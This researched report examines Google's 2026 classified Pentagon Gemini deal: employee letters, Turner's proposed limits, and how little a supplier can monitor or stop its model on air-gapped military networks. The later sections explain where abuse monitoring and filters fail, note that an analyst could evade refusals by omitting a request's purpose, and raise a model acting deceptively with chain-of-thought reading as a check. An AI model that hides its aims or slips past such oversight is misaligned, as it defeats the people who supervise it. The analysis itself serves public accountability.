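The standard on force prohibits using the company's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable, legally accountable person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. That person must form an independent judgement of the target and the risk to civilians, not just click "approve". A system fails the standard if it produces recommendations too quickly, or produces too many, for anyone to assess each one properly. For example, using Gemini to turn drone footage and intelligence reports into several hundred targets an hour for a single officer to confirm would break Turner's rule, even with that officer in the loop.

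The standard also covers AI that is only one component in a chain of targeting software, so it could apply to a model like Gemini, which could help choose a drone's targets without running on the drone. Turner exempted logistics, research without live targets, and automatic defences against incoming missiles.

The standard on surveillance prohibits what Turner calls untargeted profiling. A government customer could not use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles, risk scores or predictions about people unless the customer already had specific facts that justified investigating each person. The rule would apply whether the customer had collected the data itself or bought it from a commercial broker. Turner's rule appears to be stricter than the law on purchased data.

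Analysing an individual who is an American citizen or permanent resident, or who is on US soil, would require approval from a federal judge or a judge appointed under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. For everyone else, the military could analyse identified people as part of authorised operations, and in a war zone it could use AI to find people it did not yet know about. Neither an AI system's output nor a person's ethnicity, religion or political expression could be the sole reason for continued scrutiny of anyone, whatever their nationality.

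Turner proposed that a seven-person review body of senior staff check contracts against these standards. The chief scientist would appoint the members, with at least four from AI research, two from teams that work on defence or public-sector contracts, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. Two or three members would hold top-secret clearance and give the others unclassified summaries of secret projects. Contracts that might involve targeting or profiling would need a review before signature, normally within ten working days. Others, such as those for translation or logistics, could go ahead and be reviewed afterwards.

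The body could not block a contract. If it found that a contract broke a standard, the chief scientist or the chief executive could still proceed, but would have to explain the decision to the body in writing. Everyone working on the company's AI would receive an annual report on how many times leaders had overridden its findings. To dissolve the body, the company would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to prevent Google from dropping the system as quietly as it had dropped the exclusions from its AI Principles.

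Turner wrote that "the Company will not accept 'all lawful use' as its standard." If a customer insisted on the phrase, the company would ask for the legal memoranda showing why each intended use was lawful. Its general counsel and the cleared members of the review body would read them, and the company would then decide which uses to support. An auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance.

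Turner also restricted where the AI could run. For any use that involved either standard, the company would have to keep a live connection to the system, monitor it, and be able to suspend the service within 72 hours. On air-gapped networks it would supply only narrow models for tasks such as translation or predicting when equipment needs repair, after removing as many of their other abilities as it could. Turner would therefore have allowed some classified work. He also signed the April letter, although he did not think its refusal of all classified contracts was the right limit.

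Under the proposal, the chief scientist would choose the reviewers and could also overrule them, so a compliant chief scientist could make the review body useless. Employees would see how often leaders had overruled it, but not the findings or the leaders' reasons, which would be legally privileged. Turner accepted these weaknesses partly because he wanted to write something Google's management might adopt. For example, he presented the review as a legal defence, citing a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over torture at Abu Ghraib prison. An appeals court had upheld the verdict despite CACI's argument that it was acting under government direction.

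A larger problem was that the Pentagon would have rejected Turner's terms, as he concedes. It had just punished Anthropic for insisting on much less. Turner thinks Google could then have walked away from the deal, and that it might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier.

### Lunch with Dean and a message to Hassabis

Turner took the proposal to his lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed what else they said.

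On 1 April Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner sent it to them and got no answer. When he reminded them, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said a response would take months. He then pointed out to the senior staff that the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" in its AI contracts by 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply, and he never received their assessment. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason for this that he did not know about.

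Turner had also looked for help outside Google. On 25 February, at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit, he put a question to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and leading campaigner against autonomous weapons who chairs the association's steering committee. Russell told the audience that a company should be able to refuse a use of its product without the threat of "economic destruction". He thought that whether Google and OpenAI should take Anthropic's position was "up to them". He said the association would probably poll its members on a public statement, but according to Turner neither the poll nor the statement ever came. Turner recalls the association's interim director giving him various explanations, including a lack of time and, later, that Anthropic had already made its own statement.

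Turner recorded Russell's public remarks, but his account of the private dealings is his alone. He chose to say little about private conversations and warns readers: "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly." No commenter on the essay on the discussion site LessWrong identified themselves as Dean, Hassabis, Russell or anyone else he criticises, and their versions might be quite different. Turner also guesses at some important points. For instance, he thinks Dean never threatened to resign, because he would have expected such a threat to produce at least some binding limits in Google's eventual contract.

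### The drone-swarm contest

Google already had some kind of internal ethics review, which appears to have affected at least one decision. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed on 28 April that Google had told the government on 11 February it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon prize contest, although its proposal had been among the successful entries. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* explained that the contest was for technology to convert spoken commands into digital instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. The Pentagon said the technology would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of such systems, according to SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*.

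Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson also said the company wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. But internal records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an ethics review. The timing does not prove that the review caused the withdrawal, though Google is unlikely to have run out of resources within a few weeks of entering the contest.

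Google left the drone swarm contest two weeks before the February letter and the Dean petition, so SlashGear is wrong to place the withdrawal after an open letter by Google's AI researchers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had entered the same contest while it was defending its own limits against the Pentagon. Anthropic presumably saw a difference between passing on a person's orders to drones and letting the drones choose their own targets. In this one case, Google was more cautious than Anthropic, the company its staff wanted it to imitate.

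Turner gives Google some credit for the decision but doubts that the same review could work under an any-lawful-use contract. Reviewers can object to a drone-swarm project because they can see what it is for. Once the Pentagon has general permission to use Gemini, it does not have to tell Google about each new use, so reviewers may never have a project to examine.

### What managers told staff

Turner writes that throughout March senior managers kept telling him not to worry, saying that Google's leaders also cared about these issues and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. An unnamed DeepMind researcher gave Transformer a similar account, saying that senior management had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in and had urged employees to trust its judgement. The researcher may be a second witness or Turner himself, whom Transformer also quotes by name. Neither account identifies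 the managers.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was talking openly about its plans. On 10 March, when Google's agents were about to arrive on unclassified networks, Emil Michael told Bloomberg, "then we'll get to classified and top secret" (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). He confirmed that he was discussing this with Google. By mid-April the general press was covering the talks on classified use, including the Miami Herald in *Pentagon Weighs Google's Gemini AI for Military Use After Anthropic Fallout*.

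The managers may still have believed what they were saying. Google could negotiate over classified work and insist on limits, and managers who knew about the drone contest had a recent example of the company turning down military work. But in a memo he shared widely inside the company, Turner argued that Google would probably give in. It had complied with the government when much less was at stake, for example by giving immigration authorities a student protester's account data without first notifying the student. It had many government contracts to protect and antitrust cases to worry about, and its AI Principles had become too vague to restrict what it did. He also thought the July deadline made it unlikely that Google could wait the Pentagon out. As far as he could tell, the memo did not change any senior manager's mind.

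## What the letter of 27 April said and who signed it

In February, Google staff had asked their leaders to hold to two limits, on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons. The organisers of the April letter said the company had proposed similar limits in contract wording, to keep Gemini out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. According to AFP, they considered such safeguards technically unenforceable and pointed to a Pentagon policy that prohibits outside organisations from imposing controls on its AI systems. The signatories therefore wanted Google to take on no classified AI work at all, which went further than either of the February appeals.

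### The text

DeepMind staff coordinated the letter and addressed it to Sundar Pichai. News organisations that received copies published extracts, which overlap enough to show its main argument. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the opening, in which the signatories described themselves as employees "deeply concerned about ongoing negotiations" between Google and the US Department of Defense. They said that, as people who worked on AI, they knew such systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

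The signatories felt that working so close to the technology gave them a responsibility to "highlight and prevent its most unethical and dangerous uses". CBS News' *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work* quotes their request: "we ask you to refuse to make our AI systems available for classified workloads."

The signatories wanted AI to benefit humanity and feared its use in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways". "This includes lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but extends beyond," they wrote, as quoted in Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). They also referred to press reports about the negotiations. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Employees Sign Petition Urging CEO to Reject AI Deal*, these reports described a possible agreement for "all lawful purposes", with safeguards under discussion.

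In the letter's central passage, the signatories explained why they thought safeguards would not be enough. They wrote that the "only way to guarantee" that Google did not "become associated with such harms" was "to reject any classified workloads". Otherwise, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reports two warnings from the letter. The signatories told Pichai that the wrong decision would do "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business and role in the world". They also wrote that people were already dying, and civil liberties were already at risk "at home and abroad", because of misuses of technology the signatories were helping to build.

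The letter is not entirely clear about how much work the signatories wanted Google to refuse. Their request concerned "our AI systems", but in their reasons they wrote of rejecting "any classified workloads". Taken literally, the second phrase would also have required Google to give up its existing share of a Pentagon cloud contract that covers secret and top-secret computing. They probably meant only AI, since their complaint was about the talks over Gemini.

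Quartz, citing the news site Decrypt, reports two further demands, one for full disclosure of Google's current Pentagon contracts and one for a permanent ethics board that would include employees and evaluate proposed military deals. AFP and CBS News mention neither, so the demands may have come from the organisers rather than the letter itself.

### The signatories

The published totals differ, probably because people were still signing while reporters were writing. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports more than 560 signatures, The Next Web more than 580 and AFP more than 600. A week later, an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number had reached about a thousand. If that one source is right, several hundred people signed after Google had made the agreement they were asking it to refuse.

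Even a thousand people would be only about half a percent of Alphabet's workforce. When the letter reached Pichai, it had fewer signatures than the February letter, which about 800 Google staff had signed by The Next Web's count. Some employees may have been willing to defend two specific limits but not to oppose all classified work. The researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about the April letter because there was "no internal communication about this at all", so the total is a poor guide to how many employees agreed with it.

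About two-fifths of the signatories worked at DeepMind and a similar share at Google Cloud, with the rest spread across Alphabet, according to organisers quoted in The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). With 600 signatories, that would be roughly 240 from each division. The DeepMind figure is close to the roughly 250 signatures Turner says he and his friends collected for the Dean petition. Bloomberg's description of the signatories as "AI researchers" leaves out many of the Cloud staff, some of whom might have had to set up or support the system the Pentagon was buying.

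The organisers told The Irish Times that more than 18 senior staff had signed, including principals (a senior technical grade), directors and vice presidents. In the statement that AFP used, they said more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents had signed. Google's management could not easily dismiss the letter as the work of junior staff who knew little about the business.

About a third of the signatories, some 200 people, withheld their names. The Next Web reports that they feared retaliation. According to the organisers of the 2024 sit-ins, some of the people Google dismissed afterwards had not taken part. Signing a letter is much milder than occupying an executive's office, but an employee might reasonably have doubted that Google would always treat the two differently.

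The organisers who spoke to the press were also anonymous. One said there was currently no way to ensure that others would not use Google's tools to "cause terrible harms or erode civil liberties away from public scrutiny", and gave as examples "profiling individuals or targeting innocent civilians". Another person involved told The Irish Times that mass surveillance with AI was "a direct threat to American civil liberties", and that the danger was not theoretical because AI was already supporting authoritarianism in China. The Chinese example is good evidence that such surveillance is feasible, but little evidence of what American agencies would do.

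Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, was one of the few signatories to speak publicly under her own name. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she is Italian and joined the laboratory in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids. She began to question her place at Google when she learned about Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government.

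Liguori told Bloomberg that managers had mostly responded to staff concerns by encouraging people to trust leadership to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she said, in remarks that The Next Web reprinted. She worried most about AI agents because they can act so independently. She compared supplying them to giving away a powerful tool while "giving up on any kind of control on its usage". As an Italian living in Britain, she would also have gained little from contract terms that protected only Americans from surveillance.

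The organisers presented their campaign as a continuation of the 2018 protest. "Maven is not over," they said, and promised to keep organising until Google "draws clear, enforceable lines".

### The argument

The signatories' case for refusing classified work has four steps:

1. AI systems make mistakes and can centralise power.
2. Some military uses of these systems would be gravely harmful.
3. On classified networks, Google could neither know about such uses nor stop them.
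4. Google can therefore guarantee that it has no part in them only by refusing all classified workloads.

Few people who build AI would dispute that it makes mistakes. This applies especially to Gemini because, as the DeepMind researcher told Nolan, Google sells general-purpose models that it has not "specifically trained or evaluated" for weapons or surveillance. The signatories also worry about power. A government that wanted to watch its whole population once needed many analysts, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. With AI it would need far fewer. Better models and more testing should make mistakes rarer, but they would not address the worry about power, because a surveillance system that works well is more useful to someone who means to abuse it.

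Their claim that misuse was already causing deaths is harder to assess. The passage SiliconANGLE quoted includes no specific case, and "the technology" could mean AI in general or Google's own products. But the argument depends only on a real possibility that the Pentagon would put Gemini to a gravely harmful use, not on past harm. Hegseth had written in January that he wanted AI agents to help with everything up to "kill chain execution". People disagree about which of these uses would be wrong. Deliberately attacking civilians is illegal, so even a contract that allows any lawful use excludes it. The signatories had more reason to worry about uses that may be legal, such as some autonomous weapons and the bulk analysis of purchased records.

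The letter's argument depends mostly on the claim that Google would be unable to know or intervene. An air-gapped network has no connection to Google's own systems, and the Pentagon has a policy against outside controls. One organiser said this policy could override whatever technical safeguards Google supplied, according to IBTimes UK. The Pentagon could agree to an exception in a contract, but the network would still be cut off from Google's systems. An inspector with access to the network could report some of what Google was unable to see.

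Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified projects under the same conditions, although it had no technical way to enforce its two prohibitions. The April letter's reasoning implies that Anthropic should not have taken that work. The organisers were asking colleagues who had defended Anthropic's limits in February to support a stricter rule than Anthropic's own.

If Google could not detect or prevent harmful uses on classified networks, only refusal could guarantee that it had no part in them there. To demand refusal, the signatories also had to assume that Google should do classified work only with such a guarantee. They did not apply that standard to unclassified work, where Gemini could also be misused. An agency might, for example, use an unclassified system to analyse records bought from data brokers, since these need not be secret. Journalists, courts and members of Congress would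 be more likely to find out, which is a good reason to treat the two kinds of work differently, but Google would still have no guarantee that it played no part in misuse.

A weaker assumption would also support refusal, that even a fairly small risk is too much if the possible harm is grave and nobody outside the government could detect it. This view is reasonable, but it requires judging how likely misuse is and what the downsides of refusing would be. The signatories could avoid that judgement by using the word "guarantee".

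Refusal would also have done less to "prevent" dangerous uses than the signatories implied. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply models for classified work, so the Pentagon could have turned to them for anything Google refused. The signatories had a stronger argument when they wrote about keeping Google from becoming "associated with such harms".

### Audit, stronger terms and harmless work

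Turner's 25-page proposal addressed the same problem differently, with an independent auditor. With the right security clearance, the auditor could check the military's compliance without passing secrets to Google. This option weakens the claim that only refusal would solve the problem. The letter's general argument about classified networks supports strict terms and an independent audit at least as well as it supports a complete refusal.

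It is a much better argument for refusing the deals available in April 2026. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, an offer of strict terms and an outside auditor would almost certainly have failed. The signatories seem to have had this situation in mind, not a permanent rule. In The Next Web's fuller quotation, the sentence about the only way to guarantee Google's innocence begins with "Currently", a word that Quartz and IBTimes UK leave out. One organiser likewise said that Google must reject classified workloads "entirely for now".

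Turner explains in a footnote to *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he preferred his own terms but signed the letter because he thought refusing all classified contracts was "better than no line at all". Both his terms and the letter's would probably have required Google to turn down the deal that month.

They differ more over harmless work. Classified computing includes tasks such as scheduling spare-parts deliveries to a secret base or checking a secret budget for errors. The signatories could answer that a general-purpose model can do both logistics and targeting, and that Google could not confirm that a model supplied for logistics was used only for that. This is a strong reason not to supply Gemini, but a weak reason to withhold a program that can only predict when an engine will need repair, since nobody could use it to profile a population. Turner's proposal had made an exception for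 such narrow models.

Some secret work may also save lives, such as missile defence or analysis that helps protect civilians in a war zone, both of which Turner would have allowed. In the passages the press quoted, the signatories do not weigh the loss of such uses.

One practical advantage of a complete refusal over detailed conditions is that employees can more easily tell whether the company is keeping to it. Google would find it hard to hide for long that it was supplying AI for classified work, but whether the Pentagon was respecting a particular clause might itself be secret.

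The warning about Google's reputation appealed to the company's interests, and some evidence supported it. After OpenAI's February agreement, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned, according to Nolan. But OpenAI kept the contract and its place in the industry, so "irreparable" was probably too strong. Anthropic's experience suggested that refusing the Pentagon could also be expensive.

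### 27 and 28 April

Turner had heard rumours of a deal over the weekend of 25 and 26 April. He signed the letter and asked Jeff Dean whether he could do anything informally to help, offering to work through the weekend.

The organisers sent the letter to Pichai on Monday 27 April. Bloomberg published its report at 4:10 p.m. UTC (9:10 a.m. at Google's headquarters in California). Google did not immediately respond to requests for comment from AFP and CBS News.

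Google and the Pentagon signed their agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The time zone is unclear, so the signing came just under four hours after Bloomberg's report on the letter if the source meant Washington time, or just under seven if the source meant California time. The two sides had probably settled most of the terms before Pichai received the letter, since they are unlikely to have negotiated such an agreement in one afternoon.

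In Google's internal newsletter that Monday, Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, wrote that Google strongly supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI", according to Transformer. He did not mention an agreement. "Consensus" was an overstatement, since Anthropic was still in court over its refusal to accept that standard.

The press did not yet know about the signing. A SiliconANGLE story updated at 10:01 p.m. Eastern time still described what would happen if the deal went through. The Information, a technology news site, then broke the news. Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal. He dates the report to Monday, but Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* dates it to Tuesday 28 April. Both could be right if the story appeared late Monday evening in California,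 when it was already Tuesday on the East Coast.

The news took some time to spread. At 8:03 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) still referred to a "proposed deal". By 4:46 p.m., a Pentagon official had confirmed the news to Bloomberg, and a Google spokesperson had said the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon.

Google did not announce the agreement to its employees, who shared news stories in group chats, according to Transformer. Pichai and Dean said nothing publicly about the deal that day, though both posted about the 20th anniversary of Google Translate. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there and wondered how he was supposed to do his job that day. Liguori stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. On 4 May, Nolan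 reported that the DeepMind researcher believed many staff still did not know Google had signed anything.

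## What Google could see or stop on a classified network

The signatories of the April letter assumed that Google could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with Gemini on a classified network. They were mostly right that Google could not see it, but Google would keep some influence over what Gemini did there, mainly through choices it made before handing the model over.

### How Google polices its ordinary service

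A Google Cloud customer normally uses Gemini through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet, and Google's servers run the model and send back the answer. Google can therefore check every request on its own servers.

According to its documentation, Google uses automated classifiers, which sort text into categories, to look for signs that a customer is breaking the rules. If they flag something, Google may store the customer's requests for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them and ask the customer to explain. Google can suspend or close the account if the customer does not fix the problem. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar mix of automated and manual checks for developers who use the Gemini API outside Google Cloud.

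By default, Google does not log requests for abuse monitoring from customers with a negotiated contract, called a Cloud Master Agreement, which many large customers have. It does log these customers' use of one Gemini 4 model that is more permissive about cybersecurity work, but the logs stay inside the customer's own environment and Google's staff have no right to review them. The Pentagon negotiates its own contracts, so Google may see little of what military staff do with Gemini even on unclassified systems.

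Gemini may fail to answer a request because its developers trained it to refuse or because a separate filter blocks the request or the answer. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, customers can adjust the filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and "dangerous content". These filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google also has fixed filters, which block child sexual abuse material and some personal information. Google lists no filter for military targeting or surveillance.

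The Pentagon agreement reportedly obliges Google to help adjust Gemini's safety settings and filters. Any customer can already switch off the adjustable filters, so the clause would matter more if it also covered the fixed filters or the refusals that Google trains into the model.

### Secret and top-secret computing

The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, the kind that GenAI.mil handles, and Level 6 covers information classified as Secret. Top Secret systems need a separate authorisation.

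A government cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider reserves for public agencies. Regions for unclassified work can stay connected to the provider's other systems. Regions for secret work are cut off from the public internet, although the provider's employees with security clearances may work inside them. A company can therefore supply AI "in the cloud" without any requests reaching its ordinary servers.

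Google's main product for isolated sites is the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. Google says it first surveys the site for space, power and cooling, and then a hardware company delivers racks of servers. Someone downloads the software on a machine with internet access, carries it in on a portable drive, and checks that nobody has altered the files. Google describes the system in a datasheet as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity".

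Google had government approval for classified work well before April 2026. It had announced authorisation for Top Secret Pentagon missions and for Secret and Top Secret intelligence work. In May 2025 Palmer (2025), a vice president at Google Public Sector, announced the Level 6 authorisation for Secret military data. Three months later Gemini became generally available on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, as SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported. Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed a week before the company signed the Pentagon agreement, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services covered at Level 6.

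Google has not said publicly that the Pentagon agreement uses its air-gapped product. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the deal included API access. According to The Next Web, the talks that Emil Michael confirmed in March concerned classified cloud infrastructure, which could cover several arrangements. The air-gapped product is the most likely one because it was already approved and running Gemini, but this is an inference.

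### One request in three settings

Suppose a military analyst has 200 surveillance reports about a town and asks Gemini to rank the buildings by how likely each is to contain weapons. A commander might use the list to decide where to send a drone for a closer look, or which buildings to bomb that night.

| | Ordinary API | Connected government cloud | Air-gapped installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the request? | The analyst's agency; Google's automated checks, and its reviewers if the contract allows | The agency; Google only as far as the contract and encryption allow | The agency; possibly cleared operators on site |
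| Who can change the filters? | The agency changes the adjustable ones, Google the rest | The same | The agency, or Google on its instructions |
| Who can cut off service? | Google or the agency | Google or the agency | The agency; Google only through people on site |
| Who would learn of misuse? | The agency; Google if its checks catch it | The agency; Google if it may see the logs | The agency and its auditors; possibly cleared operators |

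Google has its best chance of noticing a problem in the ordinary setting, but even there the chance is modest. A request to rank buildings is not obviously abusive, since a relief agency looking for earthquake damage might send something similar. The text would not show whether the commander checked the list before ordering a strike. A long series of requests would reveal more. If an account sent several hundred an hour and asked for coordinates each time, a reviewer could reasonably suspect automated targeting.

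A connected government system gives Google the technical means to intervene, but not necessarily the right to monitor how the customer uses it. Google offers a connected version of Distributed Cloud that runs Gemini on hardware Google manages and links to the customer's local network. Customers can add confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a processor works on it, so that even the machine's operator cannot easily read a request. Google could still suspend the service from outside, but it would usually learn of misuse only if the customer shared its logs or someone reported it.

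On an air-gapped system, an analyst's request never leaves the Pentagon's network, so Google's headquarters would receive nothing. Under Google's *Predefined role descriptions*, "platform administrators" manage AI services and have access to stored audit logs. These administrators would presumably be military staff or contractors.

Anthropic's experience supports this picture. On 22 April, five days before Google staff sent their letter, it told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but in the California case the government offered no contrary evidence and Lin accepted the point. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the version of Claude for national security customers has a limited monitoring tool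 that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

A supplier may not know how its model was used, even after a disaster. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school.

Google's position could differ from Anthropic's because Google also runs data centres, while Anthropic only hands its model to the Pentagon or a contractor. Under its standard terms for the air-gapped product, Google offers its generative models only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution", which implies that Google or a company acting for it would run the installation. Google says infrastructure operators on such a system install updates, respond to incidents and watch security logs. If the Pentagon's installation follows this pattern,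 a few cleared people working for Google could be in the same building as the servers.

Google employees with clearance might notice that one unit was sending thousands of requests, even if they had no permission to read them. They might also be physically able to switch the system off, but doing so without the Pentagon's consent would come close to the sabotage that officials said they feared from Anthropic. If they saw something alarming, they could not describe it to a manager who lacked clearance. A Google employee might therefore know about a misuse while Pichai and the people who built Gemini did not.

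The standard terms also protect Google's property much better than they prevent misuse. A customer must tell Google promptly if an unauthorised person gains access to a Google model, but the terms don't require it to report an authorised person who uses Gemini for a forbidden purpose. Google may immediately suspend a customer for using Gemini's output to build a similar model, or on suspicion of offering Gemini to people under 18. A separate policy on prohibited uses also applies, but Google could suspend service for breaking it only if the customer's main contract allowed that. Whether the Pentagon accepted any of these terms is not public.

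### What API access protects

Google managers told worried staff that "providing API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", was a responsible way to support national security. Turner quotes this in an appendix to *Why I left Google DeepMind* and calls it misleading. He argues that most engineers who hear "API access" imagine requests going to the supplier, which can scan them. He thinks it absurd that a commander on a mission would send Google classified details in a form it could read. He guesses that Google delivers servers to a secure military site, where they answer requests through an API with no connection back to Google.

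A system can be completely cut off from Google and still offer "only API access". Under Google's terms for its air-gapped product, customers may use the generative models only through the API and may not download any part of them. The spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg therefore does not show which kind of system the Pentagon is getting. The phrase "on Google infrastructure" does not show this either, since it could refer to Google's hardware in a Pentagon building.

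API access limits what a customer can do to a model, so Turner goes too far when he calls it irrelevant. Someone who holds a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it to remove its refusals, copy it to other sites or try to adapt it for a weapon. A customer with only API access can do none of this directly. It would have to ask Google for a model with fewer refusals, so Google would at least know what change the customer wanted.

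This protection may be incomplete. The standard terms let customers retrain some Google models through the service, and Google may not use or inspect the retrained version without permission. It is unclear whether the Pentagon can retrain Gemini this way.

API access also does nothing to stop the analyst's request. If Gemini ranks the buildings, the people inside them face the same danger whether or not the Pentagon holds a copy of the model's parameters. The signatories were worried about what the military would do with Gemini's answers, and API access doesn't let Google see those answers on an isolated network.

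### OpenAI's claim that it can check

OpenAI maintains that a supplier can enforce limits on classified work. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it wrote that it would supply models only through the cloud, with safety controls that it runs itself, and would not install the models on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone. Engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI said the arrangement would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers.

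If this works as described, it seriously challenges the April letter. OpenAI would have its own checks running alongside the model and people allowed to see at least some of the results, neither of which Anthropic had. The supplier's ignorance would then depend on its contract and staffing, rather than being unavoidable in classified work. Google could in principle have asked for the same, but it seems to have settled for less. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* contrasts OpenAI's authority over its safety controls with Google's promise to help adjust its own.

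OpenAI has published too little to show that its system works. It does not say how many requests its cleared staff can read, how an updated classifier reaches the secret system, or whether staff may block a request during an operation. The only response it mentions if the government broke the terms is that it could end the contract. OpenAI is asking the public to trust an arrangement that outsiders cannot inspect, though Amodei's description of these safeguards as "safety theater" is too harsh on this evidence.

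OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The weapons clause bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI might therefore have no ground to object even if a classifier correctly recognised that an analyst was choosing buildings to bomb.

OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device. A drone that has to find targets after an enemy has jammed its radio link does need one, but some other autonomous weapons do not. A model in a data centre could select a building and pass the coordinates to a missile that has no language model on board. If no person reviewed the choice, the whole system would be selecting and attacking targets by itself. OpenAI's ban on edge devices therefore rules out only some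 autonomous weapons.

### Training and updates

Training is the strongest control Google keeps, because a trained refusal does not depend on a connection to Google. If Google trained Gemini not to choose targets for attack, Gemini would still refuse on an air-gapped network. A deployed model does not change by itself, so the refusal would last until someone installed a replacement.

Refusals are imprecise, however, because Gemini would have only the analyst's words to work from, and the analyst could leave out the purpose. A model strict enough to refuse every ranking of buildings would be useless for disaster relief and much routine intelligence work, but with a less strict model, an analyst could get help planning the strike by not mentioning it.

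The Pentagon would also look for refusals before accepting a model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested Claude with prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests.

A supplier would take a large risk by training its model to enforce limits the Pentagon hadn't agreed to. The fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude in this way helped the Pentagon win the Washington case. The safe course for Google would be to tell the Pentagon which requests Gemini refuses. But the Pentagon could then choose another supplier or ask Google to remove those refusals, so this control also depends on what Google will insist on in negotiations.

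Google could also withhold new versions. AI models quickly become outdated, and Hegseth wanted the military to have new ones within 30 days of release, so the threat of being left with an old Gemini would give Google some leverage. But it would work slowly, because the installed model would keep answering requests and Google would have to learn of a misuse before it could respond. Isolation also delays repairs. If Google discovered a dangerous fault in Gemini, the classified version would keep it until someone carried in a replacement, even though Google could fix its public service directly.

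### Oversight inside the government

An air-gapped system can still be supervised. Google's Level 6 list includes audit logging and monitoring, so the Pentagon can record who used Gemini and when. If it also keeps the requests and answers, an investigator could later reconstruct how a building got onto a list.

Turner doubts that the military has the right people to read those records. He worries that the model itself might act deceptively. Many models write out a "chain of thought", a rough account of their reasoning, before they answer. These accounts are not fully accurate, but Turner considers reading them one of the best ways to catch a model pursuing its own aims. Google cannot read them on an isolated military network, and he expects that by default nobody there will be trained to do so. He hopes the Pentagon will develop the expertise with help from CAISI, the government's AI testing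 centre. Google could help by training cleared government staff, without seeing any secrets itself.

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can investigate classified programmes and reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. Congressional committees can also demand secret briefings. Both have legal powers that no supplier could obtain by contract, and both can examine every decision from the analyst's request to the strike. They could therefore discover misuse on a classified network.

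Inspectors general are less useful for preventing misuse. They usually investigate after the event, and the defence secretary can by law halt an inquiry to protect sensitive operational plans, although Congress must be told. They mainly check whether officials followed the law and the Pentagon's own rules. If the bulk analysis of purchased records is lawful, an inspector may find nothing wrong with a use that Google's staff would say crosses their red lines. If an inspector found that a commander had bombed buildings on a list from Gemini without checking it, Google might learn of it only when the government chose to release the report.

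## The agreement Google signed and what its terms bind

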